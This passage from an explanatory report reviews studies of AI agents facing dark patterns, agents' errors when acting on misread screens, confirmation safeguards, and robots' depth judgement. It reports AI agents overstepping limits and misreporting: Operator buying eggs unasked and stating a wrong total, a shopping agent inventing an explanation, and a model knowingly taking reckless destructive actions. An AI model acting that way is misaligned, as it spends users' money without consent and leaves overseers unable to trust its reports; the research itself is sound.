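Conversely, all six agents avoided the patterns based on urgency, shaming and social proof, but they seldom mentioned manipulation in their stated reasons. GPT-4o avoided an emotionally worded offer because it was picking the first reasonably priced item. No agent recognised more than six of the 16 patterns. Stated reasons are imperfect evidence of how a model reached its choice, but these suggest that a high avoidance rate can come from habits that happen to work on the page.

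Trick wording can mislead an agent even when it has read every word. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) describes an agent that was asked whether it opposed "not allowing" the site to pass personal data on to other companies. The agent identified the double negative and worked out that opposing "not allowing" means allowing. It was trying to refuse the sharing, but it made a logical error and answered yes.

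#### Cookie banners

Nitu and colleagues' cookie-banner trials point the same way. They asked three models in Browser Use to summarise the newspaper's main article and tried three banners, with ten runs per model and banner. Each banner had a button to accept everything, while refusing took at least one more click. The table shows how often each model accepted:

| Banner | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
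|---|---|---|---|
| Strip at the bottom that the agent could ignore | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Window that blocked the page | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Window with crude, manipulative language | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The manipulative window claimed that 97.3% of users chose "full activation", and every model declined that option. The models could therefore read a banner and act on what it said. With ordinary banners, Claude and Gemini accepted all cookies even when the banner was not in their way. No model opened the detailed settings. The user had said nothing about cookies, so accepting them was not strictly an error, but many people would have wanted the agent to refuse.

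Nitu and colleagues asked the agents to look for contests and enter any they found, and gave them invented card details. The only contest was an advertised prize draw that required a paid subscription. GPT-4o and Claude bought the subscription in all ten runs and Gemini in seven. Gemini didn't buy it in the other three runs because it failed to recognise the offer as a prize draw.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones locate small targets on the screen much more accurately, which should help agents find faint close buttons but is less likely to make them untick a paid extra.

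### Why DECEPTICON found agents much worse than people

According to SusBench, agents resist dark patterns about as well as people do. Cuvin and colleagues got a very different result with 700 tasks, 600 on generated websites and 100 on archived copies of real pages. On the generated sites, dark patterns succeeded in 70.8% to 78.5% of attempts against four models in a simple agent program, 59.6% against OpenAI's o3 in Browser Use, and 31.0% against people. When the researchers removed the patterns, the agents completed at least 98.7% of the same tasks, so the patterns caused the failures.

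Several models took part in both studies. This table gives the share of dark patterns that succeeded, which for SusBench is 100% minus the avoidance rate:

| User of the website | SusBench | DECEPTICON (generated sites) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 32.5% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5 | 31.7% (Browser Use) | 70.8% (simple program) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.2% (Browser Use) | 75.6% (simple program) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.0% (Browser Use) | 68.3% (Magnitude, another agent program) |
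| Anthropic's own agent | 37.6% | 46.6% |
| OpenAI's own agent | 36.3% | 41.7% |

The two sets of tasks were about equally hard for people, but not for agents. One possible reason is the agent software, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's own agents had similar results in both studies. However, scoring accounts for much of that similarity. Guo and colleagues excluded tasks in which the agent never responded to the dark pattern, whereas Cuvin and colleagues counted every attempt. Cuvin and colleagues tested these two agents on only 60 tasks, and OpenAI's agent failed outright in 38.3% of attempts and Anthropic's in 27.6%. An agent that fails early may never reach the dark pattern. Leaving out those failures would raise the rates at which the two agents fell for dark patterns to roughly 68% and 64%, close to the other agents' rates.

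The tasks probably explain more. In DECEPTICON, sneaking, which includes preselected extras, worked in 62.5% of GPT-5's attempts and 54.5% of people's. The gap was far larger for social proof, which worked in 88.6% of GPT-5's attempts and 17.7% of people's. Agents in SusBench avoided nearly all the fake social proof, but there it typically promoted an extra that the user had not asked for, with a "No, thanks" button beside it. At least some tasks in DECEPTICON ask for the "best" product, which leaves the choice to the agent, so a claim about popularity or scarcity looks relevant to the task. Similarly, advertisements in the hotel experiment mattered least when the user had given a clear criterion.

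DECEPTICON also includes many obstruction patterns, which make the user's preferred option take more effort to reach. SusBench has no close equivalent. These patterns worked in 95.9% of GPT-5's attempts and 44.0% of people's. But the choice of patterns does not fully explain the difference between the two benchmarks' results. Sneaking made up 45 of the 100 tasks on archived real pages, and dark patterns on those pages still worked in 55.0% to 71.4% of agents' attempts, compared with 33.4% of people's.

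#### Larger models and longer reasoning

Cuvin and colleagues also report that dark patterns succeed more often against more capable models. Across four sizes of the open model Qwen2.5-VL, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, the patterns' success rate rose from about 40% to 73.7%. Part of this rise may be because larger models get far enough into a task to encounter the dark patterns. The smallest model reached the user's goal in just 11.7% of attempts.

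This can't explain what happened when Gemini 2.5 Flash received a larger reasoning budget. When the limit went from 2,048 tokens (word fragments) to 16,384, the dark patterns' success rate rose from 57.7% to 71.2%, and the share of tasks with the right outcome fell from 38.5% to 26.9%. In one task, the user wanted the best air fryer and a pop-up urged the agent to secure "Air Fryer B". The model saw the same pop-up under both budgets and closed it each time. With the small budget, it dismissed the pop-up as "classic marketing" and later picked another product. With the large one, it then reasoned that the promotion might be a sign of quality and bought Air Fryer B.

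Raising o3's reasoning effort from low to high barely changed the rate, which went from 67.2% to 70.2%. GPT-5, a strong model for its time, had the lowest rate of the four in the simple program. The experiments therefore show that capability alone gives no protection, but they don't show that every stronger model will do worse.

#### Warnings and a second look at page structure

Warning agents about dark patterns only partly protected them, which suggests that overlooking the patterns isn't the main reason they fail. When Cuvin and colleagues added general definitions and examples to the four models' instructions, the patterns' average success rate fell from 74.7% to 62.7%. It fell to 46.1% when they instead told the agent which category of dark pattern was on the site and how to respond to it, as if a perfect detector had found it. A real detector would help less, since the same models identified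 the pattern at some point in only 63% to 73% of tasks. Some of the remaining failures may still be visual, because the warning named the category without marking the element. But the agents often acknowledged the manipulation in their reasoning and then justified going along with it.

They also varied the input for GLM-4.5V, an open model. Dark patterns worked in 45.0% of its attempts when it read only the accessibility tree, and in 65.0% when it had a screenshot with labelled elements. But the model also failed outright more often without screenshots (26.7% against 11.7%), and excluding those failures shrinks the gap from 20 points to about 12. Together with the SusBench results, this gives little reason to think that either form of input is safer in general.

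### When a person watches the agent

Tang and colleagues tested whether human oversight helps. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator doing eight others. While watching, participants could let the recording continue, which counted as approval, or skip the task if they disagreed with what the agent was doing.

Avoidance was higher with human oversight for ten of the 16 dark patterns, the same for four and lower for two. It rose from 33.3% to 80.0% for pre-ticked boxes, and from 45.5% to 81.8% for trick questions. People often avoided a dark pattern without identifying it, because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them.

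Much of this success was due to Operator, the most robust of the six agents. In the first part of the study, it had avoided 11 of the patterns by itself and stopped to ask the user about the other five. When supervising the agent, people avoided only 25.0% of the forced registrations, in which a site makes an optional account look compulsory, compared with 40.0% when they worked alone. Two thirds of them also fell for hidden information while supervising. Each percentage comes from only about 11 people, and the participants could not take over from the agent as they could in real use.

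Supervising the agent also narrowed what people looked at. They reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Four participants said they had looked only at the product the agent selected, and two had inspected only the tab it opened. Thirteen had to guess why the agent made a choice, because the display showed its actions but not its reasons.

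## What harm follows when an agent acts on a misreading?

A misread screen causes harm only when the agent acts on it, and the severity depends largely on whether the user can undo the action. An agent that opens the wrong menu can close it, but nobody can recall an email that has reached the wrong person. Many actions fall in between. A user can return the wrong pair of shoes, though this takes time, and can correct a wrong calendar entry if they notice it before the date.

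### Thirteen mistakes in 100 tasks

An early measured baseline comes from OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the screenshot-based agent Operator. OpenAI ran Operator without its safeguards on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users, such as making purchases and managing email. It found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible, or possibly severe:

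- an email to the wrong recipient
- two cases in which Operator wrongly removed labels from emails in bulk
- a reminder to take medication, set for the wrong date
- the wrong item in a food delivery order

With only 100 tasks, the true error rate on such tasks could plausibly be between about 8% and 21%, and the rate of serious errors between 2% and 11%.

OpenAI does not attribute these five mistakes to vision, and each could have happened with or without a misreading. Operator may have misread a name in the address field, or read two contacts correctly and picked the wrong one. The wrong date could come from a misread calendar or a mistake in working out which day the user meant.

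### Copying keys, addresses and DNA

OpenAI did attribute a different group of errors to vision. In other tests, Operator had to copy random-looking strings, such as Bitcoin wallet addresses, DNA sequences and API keys (passwords that programs use to access a service). It almost always read the characters off the screen instead of copying and pasting them, and made mistakes.

In one test, Operator had to find the first 60 letters of an Ebola virus genome in an online archive. It reached the right page in all ten attempts but never gave the right letters. OpenAI attributes this to misread characters or miscounting, so the failure may not be purely visual. In another test, Operator created a Bitcoin wallet in only 10% of attempts, compared with 86% for GPT-4o, its underlying model. GPT-4o presumably worked through text commands, and OpenAI attributes Operator's lower success rate to its visual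 input and its dependence on a cursor.

Random strings are hard to read because the model cannot guess an unclear character from its neighbours, as it can in an ordinary word. The model must also read each character very accurately, because small error rates add up over 60 characters, as they do over the steps of a long task.

The harm from a miscopied string depends on whether a later step detects the error. A service rejects a wrong API key. Bitcoin addresses include a checksum, which lets wallet software refuse nearly every address with a wrong character. But a DNA sequence with one wrong letter is still a valid sequence, so a supplier could manufacture it without noticing the error. Wrong dates, quantities and prices are also hard to detect, because most of them look plausible.

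### Newer figures

OpenAI's later *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from a harder test, in which agents were given tasks in realistic workplace applications for email, messaging, browsing, project management and sales. The tasks contained traps, such as ambiguous instructions, similar resources and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI ran them with and without its default confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the agent should get the user's approval.

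| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

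Some categories have higher rates than the total, presumably because OpenAI calculated each one only on the tasks where that outcome could occur.

These percentages aren't directly comparable with Operator's 13 in 100, because Operator was given ordinary tasks and OpenAI counted every error that caused a nuisance. Still, Astra is probably a good deal safer than Operator was, since without the policy it caused unintended outcomes in 3.4% of tasks designed to go wrong. We don't know how much of the improvement comes from better vision, because OpenAI doesn't divide the outcomes by cause. An agent that shares the wrong one of two similar files, for example, may have misread a name or misunderstood the request.

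On a product page for businesses, OpenAI also reports that, on its internal computer-use safety benchmark, Astra's rate of unintended outcomes was 89% below that of GPT-5.6 Sol and 74.7% below that of a competitor, Claude Fable 5.1. These figures imply that Fable 5.1's rate was a little under half of Sol's, but OpenAI gives no absolute rates there.

### Asking before acting

Confirmation is the main safeguard against such mistakes. OpenAI trained Operator to ask the user before completing a purchase, sending an email or deleting something. On 607 tasks covering 20 categories of risky action, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have, on average. OpenAI (2025) repeated the test when it moved Operator to its o3 model in May 2025. The average rose to 94%, and Operator asked for confirmation on all the financial transactions in the set. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) lists scores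 of 1.00 for financial transactions, 0.98 for high-stakes communication and 0.94 for general confirmations, but doesn't define the metric.

According to OpenAI, confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by approximately 90%. The company does not explain how it arrived at this figure, but it seems to have assumed that users catch almost every mistake they are asked about. The share of mistakes that confirmations prevent is the recall (the share of mistakes about which the agent asks) multiplied by the chance that the user then notices the problem. If the recall is 92%, a 90% reduction requires users to notice about 98% of the mistakes they are asked about. If they notice only half, the reduction is 46%.

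For misreadings, $c$ may well be low, because the agent describes the action as it understands it, and a person who approves that description also approves the misreading. In one of OpenAI's examples, Operator tells the user that it has selected all the emails under a certain label and asks whether to delete them, without saying how many it has selected. If it had misread the selection, it could have asked the same question, and the user would have had to look at the inbox to notice.

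A misreading can also stop an agent from asking for approval, for example if it mistakes a "Place order" button for a "Continue" button. This might be one reason the confirmation policy cut unauthorised transactions by about four fifths for GPT-5.6 Sol but by little more than a third for Astra. Astra may already ask in the obvious cases, so the remaining unauthorised transactions may be ones it doesn't recognise as purchases. OpenAI's figures don't show whether any of these involved a misread screen.

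Two of Operator's other safeguards depend less on the agent's description. On sensitive sites such as email, "watch mode" pauses the agent when the user becomes inactive or leaves the page, so the user has the actual screen in front of them while the agent works. But Tang and colleagues found that people supervising Operator sometimes looked only at the product it had selected. Operator also refuses some high-risk tasks, including banking transactions. On OpenAI's test set, it refused 94% of the tasks it should have refused. An agent could also ask for help whenever its confidence is low, but this would catch a misreading only if the agent's confidence drops when it misreads.

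### A $31 carton of eggs

A Washington Post columnist ran into both problems, a missing confirmation and a wrong report, while testing Operator in early 2025 (the NZ Herald republished the column). The columnist logged Operator in to grocery services with saved credit cards and asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site with a $20 minimum order, then switched to Instacart and bought a dozen for $13.19 without asking. The tip and the delivery, priority, service and bag fees brought the total to $31.43.

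OpenAI acknowledged that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards. The columnist had asked it for a search, and it placed an order, which did not require misreading the screen. But Operator then reported the total as $19.68 when it was actually $31.43. The columnist thought this was probably because Instacart's checkout screen obscured some of the fees. If Operator had asked for approval and quoted the same total, the columnist could have agreed to $19.68 and still paid $31.43. The fees may not have been visible in any screenshot Operator took. In that case, better vision would not have helped, and Operator would have had to open the full list of charges, which people and agents in SusBench seldom did when a page concealed a fee.

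Another of the columnist's tests produced a clearer visual error. The columnist asked Operator to find a cheaper internet plan, and it reported one for $13 a month. The page showed "-US$13", meaning $13 less than the current $68. The columnist checked the browser window and caught the mistake only because the price seemed too low. The misreading did no harm because Operator had only made a suggestion. When the columnist asked for the full price including taxes and fees, Operator gave the right total and added that the price would rise by $16 after an introductory period.

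### Was it a misreading?

Investigators of a real incident rarely have the screen as the agent saw it, and the agent's own explanation can be worthless. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) reports an order of 72 eggs placed after Matt Smith gave an AI agent a photograph of a shopping list. According to the agent's messages, which Smith posted online, it put four cartons of 18 eggs in the cart and Smith checked out.

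When asked why, the agent first said that it could find no note explaining the number. It then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in the photograph. Smith pointed out that the list had no line for eggs, and the agent answered that it had added them without any reason. Its earlier explanation was therefore a guess, and wrong as stated. The agent could still have misread some other line as eggs, but it could equally have added them from an earlier order or made them up. If the agent's account of the checkout is right, Smith also had a chance to see the four cartons before paying and did not catch the error.

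To settle the question, someone would need the photograph, the agent's transcription of it and a log of what went into the cart. They could then give the agent a correct typed list and see whether it still ordered eggs, ideally over several runs because a single result might be due to chance. Xu and Wang could make this kind of comparison because their simulated phone provided a correct description of every screen. The comparison is harder on a live shop because prices and layouts change and many agents keep only their last few screenshots.

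An agent can cause serious harm without misreading anything. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that analyses of the model's internal workings indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. Such a model may have read the screen correctly, so counting every bad outcome as a visual failure would overstate how much harm comes from misreading.

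#### Visa's shopping test

The same difficulty applies to the largest recent figures on shopping agents. In November 2026, the payments company Visa (2026) published a test of 22 models from 12 developers on 15 shopping challenges, such as choosing a television or a laptop. Each model tried each challenge three times, for a total of 990 runs. The customer mentioned only some requirements, so the model had to ask about others, such as the budget and the video formats the television needed to support. Roberts (2026) reports in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* that an AI agent also played the customer.

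A run passed only if the model uncovered every requirement and then made the right decision, which could be to buy nothing. The models passed 57.2% of runs, with the best at 82.2% and the worst at 28.9%. About 54% of the failed runs, or roughly 23% of all runs, ended in a purchase. Some of these purchases may have been suitable, because Visa also failed models that chose a product before asking enough questions.

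Visa's results do not separate visual errors from others. It attributes failed purchases to products that did not meet the requirements and to requirements that the model never uncovered. If a model bought the wrong television because it misread a specification, the test would record this the same way as a reasoning error. Uncovering requirements through conversation clearly mattered a lot. The five models that uncovered the most requirements passed 70.2% of their runs, compared with 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest.

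The results of repeated attempts also do not separate visual errors from other causes of failure. Models passed all three attempts at a challenge 34.2% of the time, whereas the expected rate would be about 19% if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. Repeated misreadings would produce this gap, but so would any mix of stronger and weaker models or easier and harder challenges. Visa plans to test checkout, payment and order placement, the stages at which Operator bought the eggs and misreported their price, but has not yet done so.

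#### Who has a record of the screen?

When an agent buys the wrong thing, the cause also matters for deciding who pays. Roberts notes that liability for unwanted purchases by agents is still unsettled. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), which tests merchants' websites instead of agents, describes how a dispute can depend on what the agent was shown and what it accepted. The agent may have the only record of the terms displayed when it made the decision. If that record is a written summary, it will repeat any misreading, and neither the customer nor the shop can tell from it whether the page left out a fee or the agent overlooked it. A screenshot saved just before payment would show which happened, provided the agent had scrolled to the part of the page where the fee appeared.

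## How well do vision-language models judge depth and distance for a robot?

A computer-use agent only has to find a point on a flat screen, but a robot arm also needs the distance to its target, which an ordinary camera image does not record.

### Why one image does not fix distance

A small object nearby and a large one further off can cover exactly the same pixels. For an object that faces the camera,

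$$Z = \frac{fX}{x},$$

where $Z$ is the object's distance, $f$ the camera's focal length in pixels, $X$ the object's true width, and $x$ its width in the image in pixels. Suppose $f$ is 600 and a cup is 60 pixels wide. If the cup is really 6 cm wide, it stands 0.6 m away. If it is 7 cm wide, it stands 0.7 m away. A robot that assumes the wrong width closes its gripper 10 cm short of the cup or knocks it over.

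Sharper vision would do little to prevent this. Measuring the cup one pixel too narrow shifts the distance estimate by about 1 cm, while misjudging its true width by 1 cm shifts it by 10 cm. *EmbodimentSemantic* (Jaber, S N and colleagues, 2026) lists what can resolve the ambiguity: a depth sensor, a second viewpoint, motion, a known camera or object position, or knowledge of how big such objects usually are. With a single photograph, a VLM has to rely heavily on its knowledge of usual sizes.

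### Depth order is easier than metres

A robot needs several kinds of spatial judgement, and a model can be good at one and poor at another:

- relative position (the cup is left of the plate)
- depth order (the cup is nearer than the plate)
- metric distance (the cup is 62 cm away)
- matching across camera views (the cup in the wrist camera's image is the left-hand one in the overhead image)

GPT-6 Astra matched people at judging relative position in flat images in Rasheed and colleagues' tests. Older models were also good at judging depth order, but they were worse at estimating measurements. *Towards Spatial Trace with Reasoning in Vision-Language Models for Robotics* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro got 91.0% of the depth-order questions in the benchmark CV-Bench right. It scored 56.4% and 70.0% on the two parts of Q-Spatial, which asks for actual measurements.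 GPT-4o's scores dropped much further, from 86.5% to 31.7% and 37.1%.

The scores are not directly comparable, since guessing gets half of all two-way choices right, but the drop makes sense. A model can often tell which object is nearer because one overlaps the other or stands lower in the picture, without knowing the size of either. In *Metric-Bench* (2026), models were weak at estimating the distance between objects even when they were given the real dimensions of a few objects as a reference.

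#### Mean relative accuracy

Researchers often score distance estimates by mean relative accuracy (MRA). For a true distance $d$ and an estimate $\hat{d}$,

$$\text{MRA} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{\theta \in \{0.50,\,0.55,\,\dots,\,0.95\}} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\frac{|\hat{d}-d|}{d} < 1-\theta\right].$$

The score is the share of ten error tolerances, from 50% down to 5%, that the estimate meets. This measure is lenient for robotics. An estimate of 0.7 m for the cup at 0.6 m is off by 17% and scores 0.7, although the grasp would fail.

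*Seeing Is Not Measuring* (Grange and Glantz, 2026) tested three small open models from the Qwen3.5 family on 401 questions about distances between objects in scanned rooms, scoring answers by mean relative accuracy (MRA). The 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.46, the 2-billion model 0.21, and the 0.8-billion model 0.00. The largest model scored 0.29 without seeing any images, presumably by guessing typical distances in a room, so the images accounted for well under half of its score. Telling it the camera's focal length and related settings lowered its score to 0.17.

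Frontier models would probably do better, but Grange and Glantz did not run any.

### Cluttered photographs and several cameras

*SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 1,400 questions about real photographs. The photographs show 21 objects on average, and more than half of the objects are partly hidden. The questions cover relative position, depth and occlusion, orientation, size, navigation and 3D shape. When models had to answer in their own words, the best, GPT-5 mini, got 40.93% right, while people got 64.93%. With four options to choose from, the best model got 54.93% and people got 87.57%. People missed about a third of the open-ended questions, which suggests that some are hard or have more than one reasonable answer, so the human score is a better benchmark for models than 100%.

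On multiple-choice questions, GPT-5 mini scored 62.7% on relative position, 54.8% on depth and occlusion, and 44.8% on size and scale, which is the pattern one would expect from the projection formula.

Many robots carry several cameras, which in principle removes much of the ambiguity, provided the model can tell which object in one image is which in the other. Feng, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Across Views*, tested this with MV-RoboBench, a set of 1,708 five-option questions about synchronised camera images from real robot recordings. People answered 91.04% correctly and GPT-5, the best model, 56.41%. Matching objects across views was among the weakest points:

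| Question type | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching an object across views | 29.0% | 39.5% | 95.0% |
| Judging relative distance | 55.2% | 56.2% | 94.0% |
| Keeping positions consistent in 3D | 82.4% | 49.0% | 93.7% |
| Choosing a sequence of actions | 79.4% | 65.2% | 86.3% |

Two of these results call for caution. GPT-4 Turbo, working from the text alone, chose the right sequence of actions 41.7% of the time, about twice the rate of guessing, so the text of those questions partly reveals the answer. GPT-4.1 got only 6.4% of the 3D-consistency questions right, while guessing would have scored about 19%, so it seems to have made the same mistake repeatedly. Feng and colleagues also found that models with better spatial scores did better on the questions about robot actions, but no robot moved in this test, so it did not measure whether such scores predict a robot's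 success.

### When the model has to move the arm

In *VABench*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) had general-purpose models steer simulated robot arms themselves. The model first looks through frames from a video of the task done correctly and writes itself instructions. It then attempts the task in a new layout, using one colour image at a time from a camera it can reposition. It is given its gripper's position, but no depth, object coordinates or camera calibration. It specifies each movement as a number, from 1 to 100 mm along an axis or 1 to 90 degrees of rotation, and a fixed program carries it out. The 14 kinds of task include grasping a bottle, putting a cube in a bowl and handing an object from one arm to the other. Each has 20 starting layouts, and Zhang and colleagues ran every model three times.

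This is the most informative of these tests for robotics, because a model earns no credit for knowing only roughly where an object is. Qwen3.8-max completed 53.9% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 52.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51.6%, scores too close to rank. The other nine models were far behind, including GPT-5.6 Terra at 23.1% and Gemini 3.6 at 14.2%. No model completed more than 22.2% of the tasks that needed two arms.

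Three annotators then reviewed one full run of each model. The three leading models located the right target in every episode but judged the spatial relation between robot and object correctly less often. The table compares these results with those of a second experiment, in which the model could not move the camera and instead received five fixed views at every step.

| Model | Right target located | Robot–object relation correct | Tasks completed, moving the camera | Tasks completed, five fixed views |
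|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-max | 100% | 78.9% | 57.5% | 27.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 76.1% | 56.1% | 33.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 70.4% | 54.3% | 30.4% |

The success rates in the table come from single runs of 280 episodes, so they differ a little from the three-run averages.

The models scored 22 to 30 points lower when they could not control the camera, even though five views show more of the scene than one and the models no longer had to use any of their limited actions to move the camera. Placing declined most, and simple grasping far less. Qwen3.8-max put the cube in the bowl in 85% of attempts when it could choose its views and in 5% when it could not. Zhang and colleagues do not establish why scores fell. One plausible reason is that a close view beside the gripper lets a model judge which way to move the arm next, which is easier than estimating a distance. Another is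 that the model has to match five images to each other, which MV-RoboBench found models do badly.

Misjudged geometry can't explain every failure. Annotators judged that Opus 5 noticed 69.9% of its observable errors but corrected only 32.4% as it went along. Also, when Zhang and colleagues changed the objects' shapes, the containers or the layout in seven of the tasks, the success rate fell from 80.0% to 47.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 77.9% to 67.9% for Qwen3.8-max.

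In a longer task, Qwen3.8-max had to put five objects in a basket. Over 20 attempts, it placed 61 of 100 objects but never all five in one attempt. If each object had an independent 61% chance of being placed, we would expect only one or two complete baskets, so completing none is only a little worse than that.

### Google's robotics models

OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger general models since the ones tested in VABench. Google also develops a line of models specifically for robots, Gemini Robotics-ER (for "embodied reasoning"). The most detailed figures from outside Google are for an old version, ER 1.5, which *SpaceTools* (Chen, Uy and colleagues, 2025) compared with other models. ER 1.5 answered 90.5% of CV-Bench's depth-order questions correctly, but only 23.3% of the grasps it proposed met the test's standard. It scored zero on estimating an object's 3D position and orientation,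 though a zero in this comparison can also mean the answers were in the wrong format.

Graesser and Xu (2026) presented version 1.6 in April as an improvement in spatial and multi-view reasoning. Hansen and Xu announced its successor, ER 2, in July in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026). ER 2 plans the steps of a task and leaves the movement to a separate VLA, so the VLA usually handles the last few centimetres to the cup. Google reports higher scores than before on spatial questions, reading instruments and detecting whether a task succeeded, but gives no figure for errors in distance. In the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work.

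### Training on spatial data

One remedy is to train the model on real-world measurements. Zhou and colleagues trained RoboTracer on 4.5 million examples from web images, 3D scans of rooms and robot videos, and nearly half of the questions in this data involve such measurements. When told to water flowers with the can 1 to 5 cm above each one, for example, RoboTracer outputs a series of points, each with a pixel position and a depth. A motion planner then uses the projection formula to convert these points into positions in space, so the model has to learn depth but not the camera's geometry.

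The training improved question answering. On the two parts of Q-Spatial, the larger RoboTracer scored 73.3% and 78.8%, compared with 46.9% and 44.7% for NVILA-8B, the model it started from. The room scans mattered most; without them, a smaller version's overall Q-Spatial score fell from 69.6% to 33.5%.

RoboTracer also succeeded more often at robot tasks. On 19 simulated tasks, it averaged 64.0%, compared with 8.6% for the best VLA and 0.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With real robots, it succeeded in 60% of attempts to pick up the rightmost of several toy hamburgers and put it on a keyboard, and in 30% of attempts to water the flowers. It's hard to say how much of its advantage is due to better distance judgement, because RoboTracer had a motion planner that the VLAs lacked and its training data included 12 of the 19 simulated tasks. On the other seven, it still averaged 44.4%, compared with 11.6%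 for the best VLA.

*GeoBridge-VLA* (2026) adds geometric information to an existing policy, SmolVLA, and tests both versions under the same conditions, which makes the comparison cleaner. Average success on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, rose from 60.0% to 70.9% without a depth sensor. The gain was only 4.6 points on tasks that vary the spatial layout, compared with 20.8 points on tasks that vary the objects, so better distance judgement may not be the whole explanation.

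### Depth cameras

A robot can also measure depth directly. A stereo depth camera has two lenses a known distance $B$ apart. If a point shifts by $s$ pixels between the two images, its depth is $Z = fB/s$, so the robot doesn't need to know the object's size. But the camera has to find the same point in both images. It often can't on shiny, transparent or featureless surfaces, which leaves holes in the depth image.

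In *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?*, Rasool, Pack and Ahmed (2026) measured noise and holes (pixels with no depth reading) in the depth images from a real wrist camera. At the typical working distance of their simulated robot, the noise was only 0.19 mm, but 16.4% of the pixels were holes. They then added noise and holes separately to perfect depth images in simulation, and trained small imitation-learning policies (ACT policies, not VLAs) to pick up a cube.

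Depth images with realistic noise but no holes raised success by about 10 points over colour images alone, and most of the gain remained at twenty times the real noise level. With realistic holes, the change was only between -1.3 and +1.8 points. The policies had learned to ignore depth altogether, so success barely changed when Rasool and colleagues swapped in the depth image from a different scene. The VLMs that encode an object's colour and then name the wrong one similarly fail to use information they have.

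The main cause was a second input, a mask that marks which pixels are missing. Filling each hole with the nearest valid value helped only when the mask also marked every pixel as valid, which restored gains of 7 to 11 points. The holes in the simulation were placed at random, but on a real robot they may fall on the object it has to grasp, and the filled-in depth for that object would then be wrong.

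A depth camera can make a robot perform worse. Policies trained on complete depth maps and then tested on depth maps with realistic holes did worse than policies without any depth, by 14 and 27 points for two of the three visual encoders. The third encoder showed no clear difference.

There is less evidence for VLAs, but the gain is similar in size. In *SG-VLA* (2026), adding depth to a policy for household tasks raised average success to 0.60, a relative gain of 15% that implies a baseline of about 0.52. Depth has helped less with question answering. Feng and colleagues gave VLMs several aids on MV-RoboBench, including depth estimates from another model, and the effects were mixed and varied by model. But RoboTracer, which had trained with depth input, improved when it also received depth and camera data. Its share of correct movement paths on 100 real photographs rose from 39% to 45%.

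### Tools that compute the geometry

The third remedy leaves the measuring to other programs, while the model decides what to measure and in which order. Grange and Glantz let Qwen3.5-4B call a detector that draws a 3D box around each object and a solver that computes the distance between the boxes. With the best detector, WildDet3D, the model's MRA on distance rose from 0.46 to 0.74. With three weaker set-ups it fell to between 0.26 and 0.32, so poor measurements were worse than the model's unaided estimates. With perfect boxes it reached 0.94, so most of the remaining error came from the detector.

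The score for object size hardly improved, from 0.58 to 0.61, because size depends directly on the dimensions of the box, and the longest side of WildDet3D's boxes was typically 14% off. These results cover question answering only, and Grange and Glantz picked the clearest image of each object using the true object positions, which a robot would not have.

Chen and colleagues connected tools to a real robot arm. Their model, SpaceTools, has just 3 billion parameters and learned by trial and error when to call programs for pointing, depth estimation and grasp planning. The numbers of trials are tiny:

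| Model, all with the same tools | Pick up an object | Pick by spatial relation | Pick and place (partial successes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceTools | 6 of 7 | 5 of 6 | 12 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 of 7 | 3 of 6 | 11 of 14 |
| GPT-5 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 6 | 9 of 14 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, before training | 0 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 14 |

A robot can therefore work well with tools that measure for it, if the model can use them correctly. The experiment doesn't show how much the geometry tools added, because no vision-language model controlled the arm without them. The VLA π0.5 failed every trial, but it is a different kind of system, so its failure doesn't isolate the tools' effect.

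The same tools gave mixed results on question-answering tests. GPT-5's score on judging which of two points is nearer rose from 66.1% to 90.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 78.2% to 75.0%. Both models got slightly worse at RoboSpatial, a test of more general spatial questions. Chen and colleagues observed that the models called tools too often and misread the results. On the real robot, GPT-5 sometimes made up a grasp position or the camera's settings even though the tools had already supplied the correct values.

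## Do robot policies inherit the blind spots of their vision-language models?

Many robots run a vision-language-action model (VLA), which developers make by retraining a VLM to control movement. Retraining may remove weaknesses that the VLM shows when answering questions, and it may also add new ones.

### How a VLA is made

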